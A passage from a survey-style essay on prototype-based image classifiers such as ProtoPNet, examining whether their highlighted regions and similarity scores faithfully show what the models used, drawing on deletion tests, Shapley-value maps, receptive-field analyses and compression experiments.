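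One problem is the number of prototypes. Early designs gave every class a fixed quota (2,000 in all for the bird classifier), and many prototypes were redundant because related species share parts. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue in favor of prototypes but concede that too many overload a user, whose working memory holds about seven items. According to Elhadri and colleagues, people find a small set easier to interpret, but a larger set lets the model learn more meaningful prototypes, and nobody knows how to find the best number. The problem is more serious for someone reviewing the whole model than for someone checking one decision, where only a few prototypes may count.

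Because training also involves chance, different runs on the same data produce different prototypes. One run might produce a model that classifies a bird by its head, and another a model that classifies it by its wing. Both explanations can be faithful, since each describes its own model, so they don't contradict each other as two post-hoc explanations of a single model can. But a doctor who took the prototypes as a guide to what malignant lesions look like would be reading too much into them, because another run might have produced different ones. Prototypes are probably unstable because many models have nearly equal accuracy, which is also a premise of Rudin's case for interpretable models.

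The survey's remaining criticism is that prototypes lack semantics, meaning that nothing ties them to a concept people could name. It isn't clear how large a concept should be: a barb is part of a feather, which is part of a wing, which is part of a bird. Researchers have tried several remedies. ProtoConcepts illustrates each prototype with several patches, but the user still has to work out what they share. LucidPPN separates color from the other properties but leaves shape and texture unexplained. A vision-language model, which describes images in words, could write a caption such as "a bird's head with orange and blue coloring", but the caption would describe what that second model found in the patch, which may not be what the classifier used. In MMPNet, a model that combines several kinds of data over time, the prototypes can't even be inspected, because developers can't turn them back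 into anything a person could look at.

### Judging explanations by the decisions people make

The objections so far depend on the view that users ought to understand the model. Another view is that explanations are tools, to be judged by whether people make better decisions with them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes evaluating them with decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. On this view, an explanation that improves no decision has little value, even if people understand it well.

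Some researchers doubt that clinicians need explanations at all. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Nicolson and colleagues quote, recommend "rigorous internal and external validation of AI models as a more direct means" to what people want from explainability. Internal validation tests a model on new cases from the same source as its training data, and external validation tests it on cases from elsewhere, such as other hospitals. If a model passes both, a clinician has a reason to rely on it that doesn't depend on interpreting pictures.

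Earlier research on explanations gives this view some support. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on spurious correlations. They also cite a study of antidepressant prescribing in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' choices worse. Neither result comes from a prototype classifier, so they are reason for caution about prototypes but don't show that prototypes have the same problems.

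Lipton points out, however, that when to follow a model depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as on its overall accuracy. Suppose a radiologist misjudges 10 scans in 100 and a model misjudges 8. If those 8 are among the radiologist's 10, following the model every time adds no errors. If the radiologist would have judged those 8 correctly, following the model still reduces the errors from 10 to 8, but a radiologist who always knew when to overrule it would make none. An explanation that helped people recognize those 8 scans would be useful even for a thoroughly validated model.

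In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan asks whether scientists can use an opaque model to understand the world, and she also looks for the answer outside the model. She compares equally opaque deep networks, including one that recognizes melanoma from photographs of moles and another that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The melanoma model can add to understanding because dermatologists have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous. The face model's developers took its success as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but the model partly tracked grooming and the conventions of dating photographs. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon "link uncertainty", and she considers it a bigger obstacle to understanding than opacity.

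Sullivan's argument supports prototype classifiers up to a point. Medical research already connects ragged margins to cancer, so if a prototype stands for a ragged margin, nobody needs to trace the network's calculations. But that research is relevant only once we know that the model responds to the margin. The same medical knowledge existed for the skin-lesion classifier that learned a prototype for colored patches. Sullivan accepts that people need a general idea of what a model relies on, and thinks that tests such as heat maps can provide one. Critics of prototypes doubt that a picture of the matching region is enough.

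### The advocates' replies

Advocates answer that human experts are no more transparent, since doctors often can't state a rule for the similarities they recognize. They think it would be odd to demand more from a model than from the doctor using it. Karolczak and Stefanowski connect prototypes with "illness scripts", the mental pictures of typical cases that clinicians reason with. Lipton, who does not advocate prototypes, agrees that people have none of his three kinds of transparency, and adds that how we reach a decision may be separate from how we explain it.

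This argument is a good answer to anyone who insists on tracing every calculation, but a weaker one to someone who wants to know what two cases have in common, because a colleague can ask the doctor that. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy and the social sciences to argue that a good answer to a why-question is contrastive (why this outcome and not that one), selective and interactive. A printed prototype sheet is selective and can show evidence for competing classes, but a reader can't ask it a follow-up question about a smoother margin. Doctors also have similar visual systems, so cases that look alike to one usually look alike to another, whereas a network may measure similarity differently.

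The evidence for this reply is uneven. Psychologists have good evidence that people reason by similarity, and Karolczak and Stefanowski cite a study in which people preferred explanations by example to lists of influential features and understood them better. It is less clear whether such explanations help experts at work, and they concede that the cognitive benefits "remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings".

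A second reply is that partial insight can still expose errors. It rests on actual cases, such as the prototypes showing colored patches and enlarged ventricles, which people could recognize as wrong without understanding the network. Karolczak and Stefanowski expect the same during ordinary use, where a prototype that clashes with the user's own idea of the class should prompt a closer look instead of quick acceptance.

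But all these successes involve visible faults. People can easily see that a prototype beside the lesion is wrong, but a prototype on the lesion looks right even if the network matched the image's grain instead of the lesion's margin. Inspection can therefore give good reason to reject a model and much weaker reason to approve one. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe an experiment in which people who saw a model's feature weights were worse at detecting its errors than people who used a black box. They blame the feature-weight format and argue that prototypes should do better, but they report no experiment testing whether prototypes help people detect errors.

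Critics of the validation-first view say that no test can anticipate every failure. Páez argues that when data change over time, some patterns a model learned from past data may not hold in future data, and its past accuracy can't show which ones. He adds that a record of accuracy doesn't help anyone work out who was responsible for a harmful decision.

The best evidence for this reply is a model Lipton describes that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, who did die less often in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that was protecting them. External validation might well have missed the problem, since other hospitals presumably gave asthma patients extra care too.

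The case shows that validation can fail, but it supports the argument for prototypes less than it appears to. Asthma was a named entry in the patient records, so a doctor who saw that it lowered the predicted risk could object immediately. In an ultrasound classifier, a similar fault might be an unnamed property of an image patch that looks entirely reasonable.

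## Does the highlighted region show what the model used?

The argument about opaque similarity rests on the assumption that the box on the photograph is in the right place. ProtoPNet might draw a box around a woodpecker's head, for example. Whether we can conclude that something about the head raised the score, even if nobody knows what, depends on how the software draws the box and how much of the photograph the network used to compute the score.

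### How ProtoPNet draws the box

The display software makes the heat map by enlarging a prototype's 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, and interpolating smoothly between the 49 scores. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5% of the heat map's values. If those values form one compact patch, the box is roughly 50 pixels wide.

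The heat map shows 50,176 values calculated from only 49, so it looks much more detailed than the data behind it. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) warn in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that non-experts may take these values for estimates of each pixel's importance. The box can also be badly wrong when several cells have nearly equal scores, because the top 5% of values may lie in two opposite corners and the box then covers everything between them. ProtoTree, the decision-tree variant, avoids this by keeping only the best-matching cell before enlarging the grid.

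Both designs still assume that each corner of the grid describes the same corner of the photograph.

### How far a grid cell reaches

The receptive field of a grid cell is the set of pixels that can affect its features. In a convolutional network, each location in a layer is computed from a small window in the layer below, often 3 by 3 locations. With windows of that size, a location depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one layer, 5 by 5 after two, and 7 by 7 after three. Layers that keep only every other location make the field grow much faster, so in a deep network it can easily cover the whole photograph.

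Carmichael and colleagues calculated the receptive fields of the networks used in earlier prototype classifiers. For most of these networks, the average field covered 100% of the image. The smallest average, in VGG19, was still about 70%. The highlighted box marks a small region, but the score behind it may depend on every pixel. Carmichael and colleagues conclude that these models match the entire image.

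The box can even land in the wrong corner of the image. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with a tiny network whose input is a 3 by 3 image in which only the top-left pixel is lit. Each of its two layers moves every value one step down and one step to the right. The second layer also keeps only every other location, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid with the lit value in the bottom-right cell. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image would highlight the bottom right, where every pixel is dark. This artificial example shows that the architecture allows evidence to move like this, but not that it does so in real networks.

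Receptive fields have a similar limitation, because they show which pixels could affect a score but not how much each one does. A score might depend almost entirely on a small part of a field that covers the whole photograph. To estimate pixels' actual influence, researchers have traced scores back to pixels, and have altered pixels to see how the scores change.

### A watermark in the grass

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, developed a tracing method called prototypical relevance propagation. It starts with a prototype's similarity score and divides it among the values in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. A value that supplied 30% of a total receives 30% of that total's relevance. The method repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, so the resulting map depends on the network's weights, which the enlarged grid does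 not use.

One test of relevance propagation used a ProtoPNet trained on a public collection in which pictures of horses carry a photographer's watermark. One of the ten horse prototypes came from a photograph of a horse galloping across grass. ProtoPNet's own map highlighted the lower-left corner, which contained both grass and the watermark, so a reviewer couldn't tell which of them mattered. Relevance propagation gave its highest values to the watermark text. On a second photograph, ProtoPNet's map spread over the whole image, while relevance propagation again highlighted the watermark.

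Repairing the model by deleting bad prototypes is also harder in this case, because Gautam and colleagues found that most prototypes of an affected class had picked up features of the artifact. They instead recommended removing the affected photographs from the training data, and used the new maps to find them.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Researchers can test a heat map by deleting the pixels it marks as most important. If the map is right, the similarity score should fall sharply. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) ran this test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They deleted up to 2% of each image in steps of 0.1% and measured the score at the location that originally matched the prototype best. They stopped at 2% because networks can behave unpredictably on images with large holes.

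The table shows their results for new images, measured as the area under the curve of remaining similarity. Lower is better. The maximum appears to be 200, which would mean that the deletions had no effect. SmoothGrad is a general method that averages a network's sensitivity to each pixel over several noisy copies of the image.

| Model and images | Enlarged grid | Relevance propagation | SmoothGrad |
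|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (VGG19), cropped birds | 148 | 139 | 136 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cropped birds | 142 | 121 | 132 |
| ProtoPNet (ResNet50), cars | 176 | 136 | 141 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), birds | 190 | 130 | 164 |
| ProtoTree (ResNet50), cars | 181 | 142 | 168 |

The enlarged grid did worst in every row. For ProtoTree on birds, deleting the pixels the grid highlighted made almost no difference. The gaps are smaller for cropped photographs, probably because the bird fills so much of the frame that even a random guess often lands on it.

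Xu-Darme and colleagues also counted the patches that seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of their selected pixels were on the bird. In new images, 51.9% of ProtoTree's matches seemed to show background when located with the enlarged grid, but only 0.5% did when located with relevance propagation. A reviewer who trusted the enlarged grid would have rejected the model for a fault it apparently didn't have. In the horse example, the same kind of display hid a real fault.

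The deletions are also evidence that these models don't match the entire image. As the researchers deleted more of each image, the average score dropped sharply before 2% was deleted for ProtoPNet with ResNet50, and at around 7% for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG19. The scores depended heavily on a small part of the image, although the receptive fields were much larger. But this only shows that those pixels were necessary. A score that drops sharply without the bird's head may also depend on the background.

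### Changing everything except the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, changed only the pixels outside the box. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew the box around the top 10% of its heat map. An algorithm then searched, in 40 small steps, for slight changes to the other pixels that would lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the score depended only on the contents of the box, these changes would not lower it.

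In one of their examples, the score fell by 75% although every pixel in the box stayed the same. Over the whole test set, they measured how far the box moved, how much the score fell, how many prototypes of wrong classes overtook the original one, and how much accuracy changed. They compared ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPool and TesNet, a variant that measures similarity by projecting features onto a prototype instead of by distance. ProtoPNet did worst on every measure except the movement of the box, and TesNet was the most robust. Removing TesNet's special training terms made little difference, so its robustness probably comes from how it measures similarity.

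These changes are a worst case because an algorithm optimized them to lower the score. The benchmark shows that the background can control the score, but not that it usually does. Photographing the bird against a different tree might lower the score very little.

Sacha and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. Their procedure runs each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalizes any difference between the two score maps. It also covers random rectangles in half of the training images with gray or noise. Together, these steps made all four models more robust, ProtoPNet most of all. The second run added about 40% to the training time. The receptive fields stay as large as before, however, so the training discourages the network from using the area outside the highlighted region but can't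 rule it out.

### ProtoPFaith and the thousandfold gain

Wolf and colleagues judged ProtoPNet's maps by axioms that any faithful division of credit among pixels should satisfy, and found that the maps violate three. Completeness requires the credits to add up to the quantity they explain, but the values in an enlarged grid don't add up to the distance the model used. The dummy axiom requires a pixel with no effect to get no credit, but in the tiny network the dark corner gets the credit for the lit one. Sensitivity requires a pixel that changes the result to get some credit, but the box gives none to pixels outside the top 5%, even if they change the result.

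Wolf and colleagues also object to the logarithm in ProtoPNet's score because it makes the class totals nonlinear in the distances. The sums in the display are still correct, since the totals are linear in the scores. But the logarithm prevents a simple conversion of each pixel's share of a distance into a share of the class total, so they removed it from their models.

Their method, ProtoPFaith, replaces the maps with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's result among its players. The players are the pixels and the result is the squared distance to a prototype. For pixel $i$ in the set $P$ of all pixels, the value is

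$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr),$$

where $f(S)$ is the distance when only the pixels in $S$ are present and a fixed baseline value replaces the rest. In words, it is the average effect of adding the pixel, over all the combinations of other pixels that might already be there.

Suppose an image has only two regions, a bird's crown and some bark. The distance to a prototype is 10 with neither region present, 4 with the crown alone, 8 with the bark alone and 0 with both. Adding the crown lowers the distance by 6 without the bark and by 8 with it, so the crown's share is the average, 7. Adding the bark lowers the distance by 2 without the crown and by 4 with it, so the bark's share is 3. The shares add up to 10, the whole change in distance, as completeness requires.

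Computing exact Shapley values takes four distances for two regions but would take $2^{50{,}176}$ for 50,176 pixels, so ProtoPFaith uses an approximation called DASP. For sets of a given size, DASP treats the missing pixels as random uncertainty and passes averages and variances through the network instead of individual images. It then averages the effects over the set sizes. Only exact Shapley values are guaranteed to satisfy the axioms, so ProtoPFaith's maps satisfy them approximately.

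Wolf and colleagues compared the two kinds of map using the training image that each prototype came from, where the distance is zero. They removed the most important pixels on each map first. The table shows their measure of how much the distance changed. More negative values mean the removed pixels mattered more.

| Images | ProtoPNet's map | ProtoPFaith's map | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | −0.000446 | −3.72 | about 8,300 |
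| Dogs | −0.00177 | −1.85 | about 1,050 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.00136 | −8.82 | about 6,500 |

The result is good evidence that ProtoPFaith finds pixels that matter to the distance and that the original maps mostly don't, at least in these models. The ratio itself means much less, because it is so large mainly due to ProtoPNet's figures being close to zero, and ProtoPNet's usual score is most sensitive to tiny distances. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001, for example, a distance of 0.0004 lowers a perfect score from 9.2 to 7.6, while a distance of 3.7 lowers it to 0.2. The second distance is more than 9,000 times the first, but the drop in score is less than six times as large.

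The test also somewhat favors ProtoPFaith, because both the test and ProtoPFaith's Shapley values measure the effect of removing pixels. It covers only the images the prototypes came from, so it doesn't show how well the maps work on new cases. It doesn't measure whether people understand the maps either, and Wolf and colleagues concede that ProtoPFaith's are harder to interpret. On birds, ProtoPFaith's maps covered the head and body and often much of the background. On the X-rays, they included parts of the lung but also general anatomy such as the heart and spine, while most of ProtoPNet's maps pointed to the background. If a prototype draws on most of the image, a small box can't correctly show what it uses.

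### Smaller receptive fields

Carmichael and colleagues changed the network instead of the map. Their model, PixPNet, takes its features from a shallower network or an earlier layer, where each receptive field covers only part of the photograph. It highlights the exact receptive field of the best-matching cell, so changes outside that region can't lower the cell's score, although they could create a better match elsewhere. The display doesn't show which pixels inside the region mattered.

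PixPNet was somewhat less accurate with smaller receptive fields. It identified 75.3% of birds correctly when the average field covered 9.7% of the image, equivalent to a square about 70 pixels wide. Accuracy rose to 79.8% when the field covered 52.5% of the image and to 81.8% when it covered 100%. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only model of its kind that truly localizes to parts, but this can't be true of its most accurate version, in which every cell can depend on the whole photograph.

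They tested the maps by starting from random noise and restoring the original pixels, most important first, until the similarity score recovered. In the version with the 9.7% field, PixPNet's map needed 13% of the pixels and the enlarged grid needed 84%. With ResNet18, a small network, relevance propagation needed 25% of the pixels, compared with 97% for the enlarged grid. With ResNet50 it needed all of them and did slightly worse than the enlarged grid, though it had clearly beaten the grid in the deletion test with the same network. The two tests can give different results because deleting a few well-chosen pixels can destroy a score, whereas restoring it takes all the pixels that matter.

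### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

Even with perfect boxes, the few prototypes on display may not be enough to explain the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented model that tells royal penguins from emperor penguins. In one image, the strongest match is with a royal penguin's beak, at a score of 8, and the model correctly predicts "royal" by 115 points to 47. A second image could have the same beak score but match two emperor prototypes more strongly than the first image did, at 6 and 7. The model would predict "emperor" by 137 to 115, yet a display of the single best match would show the royal beak for both images.

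Soria and colleagues call an explanation abductive if every input that satisfies it must receive the same prediction. One of their algorithms adds prototypes to the explanation, highest score first, until it meets this condition. A prototype left out could have any score up to the lowest one included, so at each step the algorithm checks whether the model would still predict the same class if the missing scores were as unfavorable as possible.

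Another algorithm lists the distances for some pairs of grid cells and prototypes, and uses the triangle inequality to bound the distances it doesn't list. If a cell is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from prototype B, the cell must be between 4 and 6 from B. The algorithm adds pairs until the listed distances guarantee the prediction, then removes any unnecessary pairs.

The resulting explanations are long. For correct predictions, the prototype-by-prototype method needed an average of 12 prototypes for cars and 217 for birds. The bird model started with only ten prototypes per species, but guaranteeing a prediction also requires ruling out the other 199 species. For incorrect predictions on birds, the method based on pairs needed all 98,000 pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long explanation could serve as a warning that the prediction is uncertain.

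The guarantee applies to features in the grid, not to regions of the photograph. An explanation may show that the bottom-right cell's match with a beak prototype, together with other matches, determines the prediction. But if that cell's features depend on the whole image, the explanation doesn't show that the model used the beak.

### Isolated parts

Newer prototype classifiers often use vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and mix information from all of them into each one. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much these classifiers depend on the mixing. They processed each highlighted region without the rest of the image and checked whether the model could still classify birds. Because the models had not been trained on isolated regions, the researchers also retrained the models' last layers on such regions. The table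 gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Whole image | Isolated regions | Isolated, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

The figures after retraining are fairer, since the unfamiliar input may have caused part of the initial collapse in accuracy. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy, but the three prototype models did not. When Tomczyk and colleagues instead painted over a highlighted region with a uniform color, ProtoPNet still assigned it 84% of its original evidence. A painted-over wing could still count as evidence because information from the rest of the bird had reached the wing's patches.

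Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, prevents this by dividing the bird into six parts and processing each one separately. Some evidence depends on how two parts go together, so it also processes each of the 15 pairs of parts and credits the result to the pair. The contributions of parts and pairs add up exactly to the class total. With a network the same size as PDiscoFormer's, IsoPartFormer reached 90.7% accuracy on birds, compared with 92.2% for a version that could mix information freely.

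To check the isolation, the researchers replaced one part of an image with the same part from an image of another class. On the data sets of closely related classes, such as bird species, the swapped part's contribution favored the original class in at most 0.5% of cases and the class the new part came from in 57 to 80%. The other parts' contributions changed by no more than 0.044, possibly because the model weights each part by its share of the object's area, which a swap can alter. On birds, the rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of removing that part was 0.94, compared with 0.17 for ProtoPNet.

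IsoPartFormer sets each part's boundaries using features computed from the whole image, so the surroundings can still influence which pixels count as the wing. When a pair of parts contributes a lot, the explanation doesn't show how much each part contributed. In a pilot with 33 people, participants correctly predicted IsoPartFormer's decisions 51.5% of the time and ProtoViT's 46.5% of the time, a difference too small for a study of this size to confirm.

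### Which claims hold for which designs

A display can make a strong claim about location only if the network limits where its evidence comes from.

| Design | What the highlight supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet or ProtoTree with a deep convolutional network | Which grid cell matched best | Which pixels produced the match |
| The same models with relevance propagation | An estimate of the pixels that mattered most, often better than the box | Whether other pixels mattered too |
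| PixPNet with a small receptive field | No pixel outside the region contributed to that cell's score | Which pixels inside it did |
| PixPNet with a receptive field of 100% | Which grid cell matched best | Which pixels produced the match |
| Prototype classifiers on ordinary vision transformers | Which patches matched best | Whether the evidence came from those patches or from elsewhere |
| IsoPartFormer | The evidence came from the marked part or pair | How the surroundings affected the part's outline |

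Most of this evidence comes from photographs of birds and cars. In a medical classifier that uses a deep convolutional network and an enlarged grid, a box around a lesion is reason to suspect that the lesion affected the score. To confirm this, someone would have to change the lesion and its surroundings separately and measure the score each time.

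## What the similarity score responds to

Even a box in the right place doesn't show which visible property produced the match. Researchers have investigated this by altering images and recording how the matches change. These tests involve no human judges, and most use photographs of birds.

### Noise and compression

A comparison explains a decision only to someone who sees the same resemblance. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) therefore required that ProtoPNet score two image patches as similar exactly when a person sees them as similar. They designed one experiment for cases where the network gives a high similarity score to patches that look different to a person, and another for cases where it gives a low score to patches that look alike.

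The noise experiment started with photographs that the network classified correctly. In one, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. The researchers then made tiny changes to the photograph, calculated to move the match elsewhere. A person couldn't see the changes, but the network now matched the head prototype with the bird's stomach, at a higher score than the head had received. It still predicted the right species, so someone checking only the prediction would not have noticed that the explanation no longer made sense.

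Hoffmann and colleagues tested how often this works by trying to move the five strongest matches in each of 200 photographs. They moved at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93% for another. Counting a single moved match as a success is generous, but the rates are still very high.

The compression experiment tested whether patches that look alike to people also get similar scores. JPEG, a common image format, discards some detail to save space and leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed all the training photographs of 100 bird species, chosen at random from the 200, and left the other photographs unchanged. Developers could create a similar split by accident if they collected images from two sources. After training, the researchers compared compressed and original versions of test photographs from the compressed species.

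The two versions look almost the same to a person, but on the originals the scores of the best-matching prototypes dropped sharply. Other prototypes often replaced them at the top of the ranking, so the scores had not all fallen by the same proportion. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percent. Its last column gives the results of a countermeasure in which every training photograph had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species.

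| Network | Half the species compressed in training, same in testing | Half the species compressed in training, none in testing | Random compression in training, none in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 |

The networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when the compression was removed. If they did as well as before on the 100 untouched species, they recognized only about 9 to 18% of the birds from the 100 species whose photographs had been compressed. With the compression in place, they were three to five percentage points more accurate than networks that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs. The networks evidently used the compression traces as a clue to the species.

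A reviewer would have had little chance of noticing this. The display showed heads beside similar heads and wings beside similar wings, so the matches looked sensible. Nobody can spot a compression trace by looking at the prototypes, as people could with the colored patches in the skin-lesion classifier. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI scans and speckle in ultrasound images could cause the same trouble, though they didn't test medical images. They add that flaws are easier to notice in pictures of birds than in scans.

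### A weakness of all neural networks

An advocate of prototypes can reply that every neural network has these weaknesses, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of disturbance are known weak spots. This is a good answer to the claim that prototypes make a network unusually fragile. An ordinary classifier trained on the same half-compressed set of photographs would probably have learned the same shortcut.

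But the ordinary classifier doesn't come with a display that attributes its decision to the resemblance between two heads. ProtoPNet's display is supposed to give the reason for the prediction, and here it left out something that accounted for much of the score. That omission makes the display less informative, even though black boxes share the problem.

The compression result seems to matter more in practice, because images ordinarily differ between scanners, hospitals and file formats. Clinicians won't normally meet noise designed to mislead a network, so the noise experiment mainly shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance.

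Developers can reduce both problems, but one remedy lowers accuracy much more than the other. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks on deliberately disturbed images, their success rate in moving matches fell from 99.5% to 34% for one network and from 93% to 27% for the other, but accuracy on normal photographs also fell by about 20 points. Training with random compression made the scores steadier, though not completely steady. It lowered accuracy by about two points for ResNet-34 and by almost nothing for the other two networks. However, it only protects against compression, and developers have to know about a disturbance before they can add it to the training.

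### Changing one visual property at a time

The researchers knew that compression mattered because they had introduced it deliberately. With an unaltered prototype, someone has to search for the property that matters. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* describes a method that automatically checks whether hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture matters.

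The method makes five copies of each photograph, each with one alteration: shifted hues (a blue bird turns purple), weaker colors, lower contrast, slightly wavy outlines, or smoothed texture. ProtoPNet then scores each copy at the same location as the original, and the importance of a property is the drop in the score. In an invented example, a match scores 3.0 on the original, 1.2 after the hue change and 2.8 after the warping, so hue has an importance of 1.8 and shape only 0.2. The researchers adjusted the strength of the alterations so that each kind moved the network's features by the same average distance. Otherwise, a property could seem important just because its alteration was stronger.

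This gives an explanation for one photograph. To describe a prototype in general, the method averages the drops over all the training photographs and gives more weight to those that matched the prototype well:

$$\phi_{i,j}=\frac{\sum_k (g_{j,k}-\hat g_{i,j,k})\,g_{j,k}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}},$$

where $g_{j,k}$ is the score of prototype $j$ on photograph $k$ and $\hat g_{i,j,k}$ is its score after a change to property $i$. The weighting matters because a photograph without the relevant part has a low score to begin with, which can't drop much. Suppose one photograph scores 4 and loses 2, while another scores 0.5 and loses 0.1. The plain average is 1.05, but the weighted average is 1.79, which better describes what happens when the prototype is present.

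One of the bird prototypes shows a pair of webbed red feet. According to the method, hue matters most for this prototype and shape matters little, though a person would probably expect it to match other webbed feet. The researchers checked the method's finding by looking up the photographs of other species that matched the prototype best, and these showed red feet that were not webbed. Another prototype appears to show a red eye, but it also matched black-eyed birds well because they shared its pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

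Users who saw only the pictures would have misunderstood both prototypes, and the method corrected this by experiment. The explanation is post hoc, but it measures the classifier's own scores instead of imitating the classifier with another model. It also shows that a fixed label for each prototype can mislead. For one prototype, shape was the most important property on average, but some photographs matched that prototype mainly because of hue, texture or contrast.

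The five properties overlap, since smoothing a bird's surface can also blur its outline. A high importance for texture doesn't identify which texture matters. The method can't find a property that isn't on its list, such as compression. The researchers claim that the average importances hold for new photographs, but their evidence is a statistical test with very small p-values. In a standard test of that kind, small p-values indicate a difference between the two sets of photographs, so they don't support the claim.

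### Consistency and stability

One can check whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of the object, even without knowing which property it matched. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores for this. Both use photographs in which people have marked the positions of parts such as the beak or the tail. For every test photograph of a prototype's class, the procedure draws a box of fixed size around the prototype's best match and records which marked parts fall inside.

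Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of these photographs in which part $i$ falls inside the box of prototype $j$. Let $b_j$ be the average share in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after someone adds slight noise to the photograph. For a model with $M$ prototypes, the scores are

$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\max_i a_{ij}\ge\mu\},\qquad S_{\text{sta}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}b_j .$$

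The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The consistency score $S_{\text{con}}$ is therefore the percentage of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least a share $\mu$ of the photographs. If $\mu$ were 80%, a prototype whose box contained the beak in 27 of 30 photographs would count as consistent, but one whose box contained the beak in 15 and the tail in the other 15 would not. The stability score $S_{\text{sta}}$ is strict in another way, because a box that shifts slightly counts as changed if it loses one marked part.

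Huang and colleagues concluded that existing part-prototype networks were not interpretable enough. They also found that models with higher consistency and stability tended to be more accurate, which is some evidence against a trade-off between these properties and accuracy.

Part of the inconsistency may come from how these models learn to tell classes apart. The chipping sparrow and the field sparrow have almost identical wings. A prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing should match both birds, but training penalizes it for matching the field sparrow. To separate the two species, the network may have to give different scores to wings that look the same to a person. Huang and colleagues therefore let each prototype contribute only to its own class. They also trained the network to keep its final grid consistent with an earlier layer, where each location still describes a small area of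 the photograph. Their model did better than earlier ones on both scores and on accuracy.

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports further gains with a method that obtains prototypes from ordinarily trained networks. The method's consistency was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than that of earlier part-prototype models on four kinds of underlying network, and its stability was 11 to 24 points higher. The method's developers made these comparisons themselves. If they are right, prototypes can be consistent without being built into a network from the start.

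The two scores don't identify which property a prototype matches. A prototype that always lands on the wing may respond to the wing's color or to its bars. A prototype that responds to red wherever it appears would count as inconsistent, even though its behavior is easy to describe. Both scores also rely on enlarging the grid to locate the match, so some of the apparent inconsistency may come from misplaced boxes.

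### Several patches for one prototype

If one patch is ambiguous, showing more may help. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces ProtoConcepts, which turns each prototype from a point in latent space into a ball that can contain many training patches. The user sees the patches inside the ball and looks for what they have in common.

The score changes so that every patch in the ball counts as an equally good match. With $d$ for the squared distance from the center of the ball and $r$ for a number that sets its size, the score of a patch is

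$$s=\min\left(\log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon},\;\log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right).$$

If $r$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, patches at squared distances of 0.1 and 0.4 both score 1.10, while a patch outside the ball at a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. The displayed patches are therefore interchangeable in the model's scoring, and the display is faithful in that respect. The model also doesn't need the projection step, because its prototypes already contain real patches. During training, one additional loss term draws several prototypes of the right class towards each photograph so that the balls contain patches, and another keeps the balls small. The developers remove any empty balls after training. Ma and colleagues added the design to three existing models and reported similar accuracy.

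Several patches can help the user rule out properties that the prototype might depend on. If a prototype contains a blue wing, a blue tail and a blue head, it can't depend on the shape of the wing. This works only to the extent that the patches differ. Ten heads of the same woodpecker species all have a red crown and a long beak, and often bark behind them, so ten patches may rule out little more than one. Equal scores don't reveal which properties produced them either, since two patches can be the same distance from the center because of different properties.

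### Separating color from shape and texture

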